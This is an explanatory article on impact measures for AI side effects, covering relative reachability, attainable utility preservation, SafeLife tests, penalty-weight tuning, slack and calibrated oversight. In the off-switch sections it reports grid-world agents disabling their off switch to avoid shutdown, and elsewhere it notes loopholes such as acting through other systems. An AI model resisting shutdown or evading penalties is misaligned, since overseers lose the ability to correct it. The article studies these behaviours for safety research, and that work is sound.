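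Krakovna and colleagues tested this world with the same learning agents, three baselines and eight penalty weights as in their sushi experiment. On a scale where 1 is for taking the safe route and 0 is for pushing the box into the corner, unreachability scored 0 with every baseline, the same as with no penalty. It gave both pushes the maximum penalty, so the agent chose the shorter route. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored almost perfectly with every baseline. Pushing the box into the corner rules out every state in which it is anywhere else, far more states than pushing it sideways does.

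On AXRP, Krakovna acknowledged that one could call the unreachable starting state an artefact of this toy world, but thought it illustrated something important about degrees of irreversibility. A box against a wall can still slide along it, while a box in a corner cannot move at all. But the world contains only one box, so the test does not show whether the agent would be careful after doing a lot of damage.

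### Possible future tasks

Krakovna also said on AXRP that relative reachability had originally seemed somewhat ad hoc. The 2020 paper derives a very similar measure from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place, such as putting flowers in the vase for a dinner party. On this view, breaking the vase would not matter if nobody were ever going to use the room again.

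The agent receives an additional reward for being able to carry out possible future tasks:

*r*(*s*) = *β* · *D*(*s*) · Σ *F*(*i*) · *V*ᵢ\*(*s*)

Each future task *i* is to reach one particular state, and the agent earns 1 point for getting there. *V*ᵢ\*(*s*) is the expected value of that point, discounted for the number of steps, if the agent starts from *s* and takes the best route. *F*(*i*) is the probability that task *i* comes up, which Krakovna and colleagues set to be the same for every goal state. *D*(*s*) is the probability that the current task ends now, which is 1 if the task is complete and 1 − *γ* otherwise.

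If the only possible future task is to return to the starting state, the formula rewards reversibility. Krakovna and colleagues think such simple tasks cover many complicated ones. For example, an agent that has kept two vases whole can also do a task that needs both.

Without a baseline, this reward gives the agent a reason to interfere, as when it took the diner's sushi. Krakovna and colleagues prove this for a two-state world that moves permanently from the first state to the second unless the agent prevents it. With *γ* = 0.99, the agent has a reason to prevent the change unless tasks requiring the second state are at least 100 times as likely as tasks requiring the first.

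They therefore add an imaginary reference agent, which has spent the same number of steps following a baseline policy such as doing nothing. Both agents then head for the future task's goal, and the real agent earns its point only once both have arrived. If the real agent needs *n* steps and the reference agent needs *n*′, the task is worth *γ* to the power of the larger number. An agent that needs three steps when the reference agent needs five therefore gains nothing from being faster. If the reference agent can never arrive, because the diner has eaten the sushi, the task is worth nothing whatever the real agent does.

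In a deterministic world with the same baseline, the future-tasks method gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability. The value of the future task is the smaller of *γ*ⁿ and *γ*ⁿ′, and the relative reachability penalty for the same state is *γ*ⁿ′ minus that value. The agent cannot change *γ*ⁿ′, so any increase in the value lowers the penalty by the same amount. The future-tasks method therefore also gives the agent almost no reason to spare the hundredth vase.

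The two methods differ when chance is involved. Suppose a future task requires a vase on a loose shelf, which has a 50% chance of collapsing when anyone reaches for it. The formula treats the two agents' luck as independent, so there is a 25% chance that both get the vase. If the real agent tightens the screws in advance, that chance rises to 50%, so it has a reason to tighten them even if nobody has given it a task. With relative reachability, the penalty for this future state would be zero whether or not the agent tightened the screws.

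### Tests with boxes and coins

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in the box world, in a world with a vase on the shortest path, and in two versions of the puzzle game Sokoban. In the Sokoban worlds, the agent has to collect two or three coins, with the same number of boxes in the way. It can reach the coins sooner by pushing boxes into positions from which they cannot be recovered. The researchers used the highest penalty weight at which the agent still completed its task, so they did not need to know the side effects in advance to choose the weight. The table shows the average number of side effects per episode at the end of training.

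| Additional reward | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, learned | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Coins disappear when the agent collects them, so it can never return to the starting state after picking one up. From then on, the agent rewarded for reversibility can't lose any more of that reward by moving boxes, so it is as careless with them as an agent without the reward. The exact future-tasks agent goes around the boxes because some future tasks involve moving them.

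The exact method ran out of memory with three coins and three boxes. The learned version used a neural network to estimate how well the agent could reach any goal from any state. It prevented about two-thirds of the side effects in the largest world, and Krakovna and colleagues say it avoids them less reliably than the exact method.

### The number of states

The exact version of relative reachability must track every pair of states. Ten vases that can each be whole or broken have 1,024 states and about a million pairs. With twenty vases, there are about a trillion pairs. In 2018, Krakovna wrote that the measure was not very tractable in realistic environments.

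The agent also has to discover which states it can reach. In the 2018 experiments, it started by assuming that it could not get from any state to any other, and revised this assumption whenever it observed a new transition. An option the agent has not yet discovered therefore appears unreachable from the baseline too, and the agent receives no penalty for destroying it.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states instead. In 2020, they estimated the future-task reward from a sample of ten tasks. A random sample of ten states works well for the first vase, because each state has a 50% chance of requiring the vase to be whole, so the chance that none of them does is only 1 in 1,024. But once the agent has broken ten vases, there is a 99% chance that all ten sampled states are out of reach, in which case the sample gives the agent no reason to spare the eleventh.

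In a large world, an agent may also be unable to return to exactly the same state. An appendix to the 2018 paper therefore proposes partial credit for getting close. The credit for reaching a state at distance *δ* from the target is e to the power of −*δ*, which is 1 for an exact match and about 0.37 for a distance of 1. The designer must still choose how to measure distance. Physical distance would again give too much weight to the positions of atoms.

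### Counting every state equally

Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, so the penalty for damaging something depends on how many states the damage makes unreachable. Suppose a room contains a cheap vase, which the robot can put in any of nine places or break, and an irreplaceable fresco, which is either intact or ruined. There are 10 × 2 = 20 states. Breaking the vase rules out 18 of them, for a penalty of 0.9. Ruining the fresco rules out only 10, for a penalty of 0.5, so a robot minimising the penalty would ruin the fresco rather than break the vase.

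The result also depends on how detailed the description of the world is. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out that nobody could return all the air molecules in a room to their earlier positions. Krakovna replied that the description should be as coarse as possible while still capturing the differences people care about. It can leave out the positions of air molecules, but it should distinguish green vases from red ones if people prefer green. Krakovna hoped that a household robot trained on tasks set by people would learn suitable features on its own, but had not tried to build one.

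*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) gives an example in which even a description in terms of large objects fails. An AI realises that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial by comparison.

One solution is to weight each state differently, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback. This requires information about human values, but Krakovna said on AXRP that an impact measure probably cannot be useful without any such information. In an example that Krakovna attributed to Armstrong, a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, which matters if the water is special but may not if it is ordinary.

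Naiff and Goel argue that learning what counts as a large impact should still be easier than learning everything people value. People who disagree about whether an invasion is good can agree that it is a major event. An agent can also be cautious and treat an action as high-impact if anybody thinks it is, although this makes the agent less useful. This is a reasonable argument for using fairly rough weights, but a robot choosing between the vase and the fresco still needs to know which matters more.

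Relative reachability also accounts only for the time it takes to reach a state. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent may be able to reach a state in one step but lose a great deal of reward by doing so. If the robot could replace a broken vase within minutes by spending its owner's savings, breaking the vase would count as a very small loss.

Finally, the measure counts only what the agent itself can reach. A robot that locks a family out of their house but keeps the key can still reach every state it could reach before, so the measure does not penalise it. Naiff and Goel warn more generally that a powerful enough agent could have a large impact while keeping its own options open.

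Krakovna and colleagues found a related problem in a world where an agent can disable its off switch to avoid being shut down before it reaches its goal. With a baseline of inaction since the start, the agent disabled the switch when relative reachability counted only losses, but left it alone when the measure also counted gains. However, they note that penalising gains can also make it harder for an agent to bring about changes people want.

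## Measuring changes in what could be achieved

Relative reachability counts the states an agent can still reach, while *attainable utility preservation* measures how well the agent could still pursue other goals. Alex Turner introduced attainable utility preservation in *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), which defines impact as a change in an agent's ability to achieve goals. Making one paperclip has little impact because the agent can use its remaining energy for almost anything else, but turning the planet into paperclips has a huge impact because the agent can never get back the energy it used.

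In their 2019 paper, Turner and colleagues imagine designers who give a factory robot a reward, watch what it does and correct the reward when it makes mistakes. This works if the robot has gone to the wrong place, but not if it has broken an expensive machine and can no longer do what the designers wanted. The robot should therefore stay able to pursue whatever goal the designers eventually settle on. Nobody can tell it that goal yet, so it preserves its ability to pursue a set of *auxiliary goals* instead. Turner and colleagues hope that anything which damages its ability to pursue the right goal will also affect its ability to pursue some of these.

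### The penalty

Each auxiliary goal *i* has its own reward function and therefore its own Q-value, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*), for an agent that does its best for that goal after taking action *a*. The agent compares this with the Q-value of the no-op, ∅, and adds up the differences:

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

The vertical bars mean that a rise of 5 counts as much as a fall of 5. The agent then divides the penalty by a scale, which is usually the total it could achieve after a no-op:

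scale(*s*) = Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

Its reward for each step is the task reward minus *λ* times the scaled penalty.

Suppose the crossing robot has two auxiliary goals, arranging flowers in the vase and sorting the post. Each is worth 10 points if the robot does nothing. The robot could walk through the vase or pick up a master key that would make both jobs quicker.

| Action | Flowers | Post | Penalty | Scaled penalty |
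|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Break the vase | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Take the master key | 15 | 15 | 10 | 0.5 |

The direct route earns the robot 46 points and the detour 44. If its other steps incur no penalty, the robot will take the detour when *λ* is greater than 4.

Dividing by the scale removes the units, so the scaled penalty stays at 0.5 if the designer multiplies every auxiliary reward by 100. But it changes if the designer adds a constant. Suppose each auxiliary goal also gave 1 point per step whatever the robot did. With a discount of 0.996, every Q-value would rise by 250. The penalty for breaking the vase would still be 10 points, but the scale would rise from 20 to 520, so the scaled penalty would fall to 0.02. Turner and colleagues also let the designer divide by the penalty for some mild action, and they show that neither change affects this version.

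If each state has its own auxiliary goal, which rewards only reaching that state, the measure is close to relative reachability. Krakovna and colleagues class both as value-difference measures, which compare what an agent could achieve from the current state with what it could achieve from the baseline. With other sets of goals, the two measures can give quite different penalties. Suppose a room has a hundred vases and the robot has a hundred auxiliary goals, each worth 10 points and needing a different vase. Breaking the first vase loses 10 of the 1,000 points, so the scaled penalty is 0.01. Breaking the last one loses all 10 remaining points, so the penalty is 1. Relative reachability instead gives a large penalty for the first vase and almost none for the hundredth.

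### Why gains count

Turner and colleagues penalise a robot for gains in what it could achieve, even when those gains would make it better at doing what people want, because people also have to be able to correct it.

Suppose the designers are about to switch the robot off. It can do nothing once it is off, so its two auxiliary goals are worth 0 each in the baseline. If it disables the switch, they are worth 10 each. A measure that counts only losses gives a penalty of 0 for this, while one that adds up absolute differences gives 20 before scaling. Now suppose nobody plans to switch the robot off. The goals are then worth 10 each in the baseline, and shutting itself down would reduce both to 0, which again gives a penalty of 20 before scaling. The measure based on absolute differences therefore discourages the robot both from resisting shutdown and from shutting itself down.

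Krakovna and colleagues' off-switch tests support this reasoning. With both attainable utility and relative reachability, using a baseline of inaction since the start, the agent disabled the switch when the measure counted only losses but left it alone when the measure also counted gains.

With the starting-state baseline, every penalty kept the agent away from the switch, probably because disabling it is irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues have no results for stepwise inaction in this world, because they compute rollouts in a way that requires a deterministic environment. They note that the pattern does not hold in a similar grid world where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues. The result therefore depends on how the simulation represents being switched off.

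A drawback of this protection is that the measure also penalises useful gains. A robot that repairs a broken lift can then reach every floor, which makes its auxiliary goals upstairs easier to achieve, and the measure penalises this much as it would penalise breaking a working lift. The penalty applies only to changes in the robot's own abilities, though, so proofreading a letter for its owner may be very useful and incur almost no penalty.

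A theorem in Turner's 2018 post shows that if an action makes an agent better able to achieve its own goal than doing nothing would, it also changes the agent's ability to achieve at least one other goal. An agent whose auxiliary goals included every goal that a computer could represent would therefore be penalised for every useful step. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, quoted in Barnett's *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (2019), was not convinced that such an agent could do anything useful. He thought it hard for any measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophic plan and still let the agent do some useful work. The theorem does not show how large the penalty is, so only tests can settle whether a particular agent gets its work done.

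### Five small grids

Turner and colleagues ran their first full set of tests in five grid worlds. In the first, the agent can push a crate irreversibly into a corner. In the second, a person paces across the agent's path. The third has the off switch. The fourth has a vase on a conveyor belt, and the agent earns its reward by rescuing the vase. In the fifth, a pallet moves towards a person, and the agent should not stop the pallet. The agent earns 1 point for completing the task, and the researchers subtract 2 points from a hidden score if it causes the side effect.

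Each of the 30 auxiliary goals gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. A learning agent learned the Q-values over 6,000 episodes. The main agents then planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid, comparing rollouts of their actions with rollouts of doing nothing. Other experiments changed one design choice at a time.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
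|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Counts only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Inaction since the start | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Learning agent without rollouts | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

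In the off-switch world, the agent cannot both reach its goal and leave the switch alone, so a pass there means an unfinished task.

The version of relative reachability in the table counted only losses and used a baseline of inaction since the start, so the comparison does not establish that auxiliary goals work better than reachability. Turner and colleagues attribute their better results to using a different baseline and counting gains as well as losses, and they expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests with the same two changes. Auxiliary goals more clearly have an advantage in computation, because the agent learns one set of Q-values per goal and does not need to track every pair of states.

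Five goals, far fewer than 30, were enough for the learning agent to keep the crate out of the corner, although none of them was specifically about crates.

The discount factor mattered more. If the best square for an auxiliary goal is one step further away, the goal's value falls by 0.4% with a discount factor of 0.996 and by 10% with a discount factor of 0.9. With a low discount factor, the agent therefore incurs a large penalty just for moving. Performance also fell as the discount factor approached 1, because the Q-values took longer to learn.

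### SafeLife

These grids have a few dozen states and one possible side effect each. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the method to SafeLife, whose worlds have billions of states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid comes to life, dies or stays the same depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent can walk around and create or destroy the cells next to it. No cell is born or dies in the eight squares around the agent, so the agent can disturb a moving pattern just by coming close.

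The agent's reward depends on grey or red cells, not green ones. At the end of an episode, the researchers compare the layout of the green cells with the layout they would have had without the agent. The side-effect score is the amount of rearranging needed to turn one layout into the other. Disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4 to the score.

Completely random goals would have taken far too long to learn in worlds this large, so the researchers generated a single auxiliary goal from the agent's own observations. They had the agent move at random for 100,000 steps and used the images it recorded to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it from the compressed version. This autoencoder compressed each image to a single number, which served as the auxiliary reward without anyone choosing what it should represent. The researchers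 then trained a second network for a million steps to maximise that number, and this network supplied the Q-values for the penalty. Finally, the agent trained on its task for 3.9 million steps while the penalty weight gradually rose.

Two of the four comparison agents used standard learning algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and a deep Q-network (DQN), without any penalty. The third used a random formula in place of the autoencoder. The fourth was penalised for every cell that differed from the start of the episode. The researchers trained the agents on sets of eight worlds and tested them in the same worlds, usually with four sets per task and five random seeds per set.

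| Task | Side effects as a share of PPO's | Reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns | 28% | higher |
| Build grey patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build grey patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

The method prevented the fewest side effects in the task where the agent had to remove red cells. The agent penalised for any difference from the starting state caused far fewer side effects in that task, but it earned less reward. It also caused fewer side effects and earned less reward in the task with extra green cells. In both tasks the world hardly changes by itself, so a penalty for any change is nearly the same as the hidden score. When yellow cells appeared at random, the same agent moved erratically and usually earned no reward.

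The random formula halved the side effects in the task with yellow cells but reduced them only slightly in the others, so how well the method works depends on the auxiliary goal.

The 28% figure may overstate the benefit. In a separate set of runs on the same task, the agent earned 98% of PPO's reward and caused just over half as many side effects. The benefit was much smaller when every episode took place in a new world. There, the agent caused 22% fewer side effects than PPO but earned 19% less reward. A version that compressed each image into 16 numbers reduced side effects by about the same amount and earned nearly as much reward as PPO.

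The agent performed worse with more auxiliary goals. With one goal, the average reward was 30.9 and the side-effect score was 2.19. With four, the reward fell to 9.6 and the side-effect score rose to 3.77. With eight, the agent earned almost nothing. This surprised the researchers, because extra goals had helped in the small grids. The SafeLife version of the formula averages over the goals, so adding goals should not in itself have increased the penalty.

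On two tasks the agent earned more than PPO and learned faster once the penalty began. Turner and colleagues suspect the penalty happened to guide the agent towards its task. If so, some of the good result comes from faster learning and might disappear with an agent that had already mastered the task. They also note that the method doesn't prevent serious mistakes during training.

These results are from 2019 and 2020, for agents that knew nothing about the world before training. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method from Q-values to other kinds of scores and adjusts the penalty weight while the agent runs.

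### What random goals can protect

Many goals depend on the same things. A robot with a flat battery can't arrange flowers or sort the post, and a broken machine can't make any of its products. Turner and colleagues think that an agent's ability to achieve different goals therefore tends to rise and fall together, so that a drop in its ability to achieve even a meaningless goal is some evidence that it has become less able to achieve a meaningful one.

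Suppose the robot can choose which vases in a room to break, if any, but cannot repair them, and can then keep the resulting arrangement of whole and broken vases. Each auxiliary goal assigns a random reward between 0 and 1 to every arrangement. The value of a goal is the highest reward among the arrangements the robot can still reach. If there are *n* of these, the value averages *n*/(*n* + 1).

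With one vase, there are two arrangements. Breaking the vase leaves one, so the average value of the best available arrangement falls from 2/3 to 1/2, a loss of 25%. With ten vases, there are 1,024 arrangements. Breaking the first vase rules out half of them, including the best arrangement for half of all random goals. If five random goals are used, the chance that none of them is affected is therefore only 1 in 32. But when a goal's best arrangement is ruled out, another that is almost as good nearly always remains, so the average value falls only from 0.9990 to 0.9981, a loss of about 0.1%. In a room with many breakable things, a penalty based on purely random goals will usually be above zero for the first breakage, but very small.

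Goals with more structure can do better, since a robot can't arrange flowers without a vase. Turner and colleagues suggest training a robot first to handle vases, then to clean and then to make products, and using these tasks as auxiliary goals when it moves on to more ambitious work. The designer would not have to list what each task depends on. A robot with the auxiliary goal of keeping a building warm would be penalised for using a solvent that makes the windows fall out, even if nobody had thought about the glue holding them in, as long as the robot could predict the result.

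Like relative reachability, the method misses harm that leaves the robot's own abilities unchanged. If a cleaning robot throws away a family's photographs, it can still clean, arrange flowers and sort the post as well as before. The designer could add a goal that requires the photographs, but would have to think of them first. Turner and colleagues say that distant effects may not show up in the agent's auxiliary values either.

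People's abilities also differ from the robot's. In the comments on Barnett's article, Turner pointed out that a thief who has stolen a television could easily give it back, but the owner may not be able to make him. A penalty on gains covers some of these cases, because an agent that takes control away from people often becomes more capable. The penalty does not cover an agent that gets another system to act for it, a loophole that Naiff and Goel discuss.

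A contributor to a 2019 forum thread, *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, suspected that real side effects are too complicated to capture without a lot of human input. With that much input, one could teach the agent human values directly instead of using an impact measure. The contributor thought that attainable utility preservation tries to avoid this problem by aiming to prevent only catastrophic side effects.

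In 2018, Turner suggested that the choice of auxiliary goals might hardly matter for advanced agents, because power is useful for nearly all goals, as he and his colleagues later proved for many optimal policies. The agent's own goal might then be the only auxiliary goal needed. An agent told to make paperclips would be penalised whenever it became much better or worse at making paperclips in future. The penalty would be small for making one paperclip and large for disabling the off switch. By 2019, Turner considered this the point of the method and called the earlier version, with every possible goal in the set, a "red herring". But an agent with only this auxiliary goal would have no reason to spare a vase that was no use for making paperclips. Preventing a takeover and protecting objects like the vase may need different auxiliary goals.

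### Turner's later view

Turner became much less hopeful about the method. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), he called it "pointless for AGI alignment" (making artificial general intelligence do what people want). He wrote that he should have stopped working on impact measures much earlier. He was still impressed that preserving an agent's ability to pursue one random goal had made the agent cautious in complicated surroundings. A commenter agreed that impact measures were not very useful for alignment, apart from clearing up confusion, and had also moved on to other work.

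In October 2024, Turner wrote that the vase example now seemed quaint. He found it hard to imagine a robot based on a language model understanding that its owner wanted a clean room and then breaking vases to finish sooner. It might well break them by misjudging the effects of its actions, and a penalty on predicted impact would not prevent that. He thought the method might still help language-model agents recognise when to check with users before doing something drastic, although asking the agents to check might work just as well.

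## How much weight the penalty gets

Krakovna and colleagues rely on the penalty weight to make an agent avoid breaking the vase but still break eggs for an omelette. They give no numbers for these two cases, so the numbers below are only an illustration.

### Break-even weights

Suppose one robot does both jobs and measures change by relative reachability, which gives 0.5 for one broken vase and 0.75 for two broken eggs. Going around the vase takes two extra steps and costs 2 points. The robot therefore spares the vase if

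0.5 × *β* > 2, so *β* > 4

The omelette is worth 50 points, and leaving the kitchen alone is worth nothing. The robot therefore cooks if

50 − 0.75 × *β* > 0, so *β* < 66.7

Any weight *β* between 4 and about 67 produces both wanted behaviours. But if somebody moves the furniture so that the detour takes 40 extra steps, the robot spares the vase only when *β* is above 80, and at that weight it doesn't make the omelette, so no single weight produces both.

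The weight has to be high enough that the robot takes every precaution the designer wants, including the one that gives up the most reward per unit of change avoided. It also has to be low enough that the robot still does every job, including the one that earns the least reward per unit of change caused. Giving the robot more jobs can narrow this range of weights but never widen it.

The order of the jobs matters too. With relative reachability, each further breakage adds half as much to the penalty as the one before. Once the robot has cracked four eggs, breaking the vase adds only about 0.03, so *β* has to exceed 64 for the robot to take even the two-step detour around it. But the robot will make a four-egg omelette worth 50 points only if *β* is below about 53, so no single weight allows the omelette and then protects the vase.

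The weight also caps the penalty for damage, because relative reachability never exceeds 1. With *β* = 10, the robot will break everything in the house if that earns it more than 10 extra points.

### What the number means

Turner and colleagues say that the penalty's weight, *λ*, loosely expresses how wrong the designer believes the task reward might be. But *λ* also depends on the reward's units. They show that if the task reward is multiplied by ten, *λ* must be too, or the agent's behaviour may change. A weight that works for one robot is therefore a poor guide to the right weight for a robot with a different scoring system.

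In the five small grids, the penalty's scale sets an upper limit of 1 on its weight, *λ*. Reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. The scaled penalty for this last step is therefore 1, and the agent receives 1 − *λ*. If *λ* is above 1, that reward is negative and the agent never finishes. The default in these experiments was 0.67.

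Two versions of the agent, one without rollouts and one with the starting-state baseline, left the off switch alone only when *λ* was above 1. At that weight, they would not have finished any task that ends at a goal square, so no single weight would have let them both leave the switch alone and complete such tasks.

Sometimes the deviation measure is at fault. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and incurs a penalty for each tonne of waste, whatever the waste contains. Suppose two reactions both earn 100 points, but one releases 1 tonne of toxic waste and the other 2 tonnes of oxygen. If the penalty has weight *λ*, the toxic reaction scores 100 − *λ* and the harmless one 100 − 2*λ*. The system chooses the toxic reaction when the weight is between 0 and 100, and shuts the plant down when it is above 100. No weight makes it choose the harmless reaction,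 because the measure does not distinguish toxic waste from oxygen.

### Hard limits

A designer could instead forbid every plan whose measured change exceeds a fixed limit. This works worse than a weight for the vase and the eggs. Protecting the vase requires a limit below 0.5, but allowing a two-egg omelette requires a limit of at least 0.75. No limit does both, even when the detour takes only two steps, because a limit applies regardless of how much the agent would gain.

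A limit on a specific kind of damage avoids this problem. A robot that must never break a vase will take a detour of any length to avoid breaking one, but it can still break eggs. Krakovna and colleagues think constraints work well when the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid, but are too inflexible as a general way to prevent side effects.

A designer can use a penalty weight to express a limit. Lindner and colleagues point out that the weight, *λ*, can act as a Lagrange multiplier, the weight at which an agent with a penalty picks the same plan as an agent with a limit. It equals the extra task reward the agent could earn, per unit of change, if the limit were slightly looser.

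The match can fail when the agent has only a few plans to choose from. Suppose a third route across the room takes five steps, earns 45 points and chips the vase, which counts as a change of 0.3. With a limit of 0.4, the robot picks this route. But the route beats the detour only if *β* is below 3.3 and beats the direct route only if *β* is above 5, so no weight makes the robot choose it.

### An allowance for lost performance

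Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, limit the loss in task performance instead. The designer chooses the *slack*, *δ*, which is the maximum expected task reward the agent may give up to reduce side effects. The agent works out the highest expected task reward it could achieve, then picks the plan with the least harmful side effects among those within *δ* of that reward.

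With a slack of 2 points, the crossing robot may choose any plan that earns at least 44, so it goes around the vase. A slack between 40 and 50 also solves the case that no single weight could, because the robot accepts the 40-step detour but still cooks, since refusing would lose it 50 points.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) gives several reasons for preferring slack to a weight. The task and the side effects may have different units, such as the time it takes to push a box and the cost of cleaning a rug. Weights are hard to tune and may not guarantee any particular level of task performance. Slack is also easier for users to understand, because it is a direct limit on how much worse the agent may do its job.

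Their planner applies the slack to one action at a time. An action is available for reducing side effects only if

max *Q*(*s*, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*) ≤ (1 − *γ*) · *δ*

where *Q* is the Q-value for the task and the maximum is over all actions *a*′. The factor 1 − *γ* keeps the total loss within *δ* even if the agent gives up a little at every step. But it also makes the rule strict about single expensive choices. With *γ* = 0.95 and a slack of 40, no one action may lose more than 2 points, so the planner would reject a 40-step detour that the robot has to choose all at once.

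If the agent knows which actions cause side effects, it can calculate how much slack it needs to avoid them. It finds the best plan, then removes every harmful action and plans again. The slack is the difference in task reward between the two plans. For the crossing robot, the slack is 46 − 44 = 2. If breaking eggs counts as a side effect, there is no harmless way to make an omelette, so the algorithm returns an infinite slack and the user has to choose the slack instead.

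The user may also reject the calculated slack. Saisubramanian and colleagues expect that some owners would rather put up with a dirty rug than have a robot take ten times as long to push a box around it. The agent does not weigh this trade-off itself, and will use all its slack even if the last part achieves very little. In one of their examples, giving up a quarter of the task reward leaves a side-effect penalty of 3, and giving up half removes the penalty completely. An agent allowed to give up half will do so, whether or not removing the last 3 points of penalty is worth another quarter of the reward.

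One test of the method used a simulated world where a car loses 2 points per move for driving through puddles slowly and 1 point for driving through them quickly. Driving quickly splashes water, which is worse if there are pedestrians nearby, and the car had to learn this from feedback. After feedback on 500 randomly chosen situations, it caused far fewer side effects. Human demonstrations helped less reliably, partly because they gave no information about places the demonstrator never visited.

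Saisubramanian and colleagues limit the approach to side effects that are undesirable but not dangerous. The agent puts its task first, so it will accept any harm it can't avoid within the slack. This is reasonable for splashing water, but not for running somebody over.

### Finding a weight

Researchers have usually found penalty weights by trial and error. In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues used the weight that gave the best hidden score, but a deployed agent has no such score. They also picked a separate weight for each penalty in each grid world, whereas a household robot would need one weight that works for all its jobs.

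Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent completes its task, so the designer has to check only whether the task gets done. In their crate world, side effects appeared only at low weights, so stopping at the first weight that worked would have avoided them. Krakovna and colleagues chose their weights in a similar way in 2020.

Lindner and colleagues object that the search may jump from a weight where the agent does nothing to one where it is unsafe. If the omelette were worth only 4.5 points, the usable range would shrink to between 4 and 6. A search that went from 10 to 3 would miss this range, because the robot does not cook at 10 and breaks the vase at 3. Armstrong and Levinstein had already warned that the range of useful weights could be very small and hard to find safely.

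Lowering the penalty weight *β* more gradually helps only if there is a weight at which the robot both cooks and spares the vase. When the detour takes 40 steps, a designer who slowly lowers *β* from 100 will see the robot start cooking at about 66, but by then it has already stopped sparing the vase. If the tests cover only the kitchen, the designer will think the search has succeeded.

Lindner and colleagues therefore want designers to test the weight, baseline and deviation measure in a series of environments that increasingly resemble the real one. For example, a designer could run a trading system on historical data and then on deliberately extreme inputs. They also suggest that an agent could ask its designer for feedback when a plan has a high measured impact, instead of simply subtracting a penalty. This could help when a valuable task requires a large change, since the decision would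 no longer depend on the weight alone.

### Adjusting the weight during use

A designer who can't find the right weight in advance could let it change as the agent works. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, May 2026) proposes a way to do this called *Calibrated Collective Oversight*. It uses a variant of attainable utility preservation that replaces the Q-values of auxiliary goals with scores from a group of evaluators, which could be small language models, hand-written safety checks or anything else that produces a number.

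For each possible action *a*, every evaluator *i* gives a score *q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*). The method compares this with the evaluator's score for a cautious *baseline action*, *a*₀, such as doing nothing or handing the decision to a human:

Δ(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)|

The agent then takes the action with the highest value of *U*(*s*, *a*) − *λ*ₜ · Δ(*s*, *a*), where *U* is its own rating of the action. After each step, it observes a loss, *ℓ*ₜ, between 0 for no harm and 1 for the worst harm, and updates the weight:

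*λ*ₜ₊₁ = *λ*ₜ + *η* · (*ℓ*ₜ − *α*)

*α* is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and *η* sets how quickly the weight *λ* changes. With *α* = 10% and *η* = 0.1, a harmful step with a loss of 1 raises *λ* by 0.09, and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01. The increase from one harmful step therefore offsets the decrease from nine harmless ones, which keeps the long-run rate of harm at about one in ten.

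If the agent behaves well for a long time, the penalty's weight *λ* keeps falling until the agent either starts to cause harm or no longer has any reason to. The method is therefore not designed to make harm as rare as possible. The basic rule also lets *λ* become negative, which would reward actions that the evaluators score differently from the baseline, so a designer would need to stop *λ* at zero.

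### The guarantee

The proof uses the same break-even calculation as the omelette example. For each action that the agent rates above the baseline, the method divides the difference in rating by the penalty. Let *L* be the largest of these ratios. Once *λ* reaches *L*, the agent always takes the baseline action, which by assumption causes no loss. The weight *λ* then stops rising, so it never goes above *L* + *η*.

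After *n* steps, the weight equals its starting value, *λ*₀, plus *η* times the total loss in excess of *αn*. Since the weight has a ceiling, the excess loss has one too, which gives

average loss ≤ *α* + ((*L* − *λ*₀) / *η* + 1) / *n*

Suppose *L* is 1, *λ*₀ is 0, *η* is 0.1 and the target is 10%. The bound is then 21% after 100 steps and about 11% after 1,000. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, including one an adversary has chosen.

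The guarantee depends on the baseline action being safe in every situation. Declining to answer a question may always be safe, but letting go of a steering wheel is not always safe. At least one evaluator must also score each alternative differently from the baseline action. If every evaluator gives a harmful action the same score as the baseline action, the penalty for the harmful action is zero, and no weight will stop the agent from taking it.

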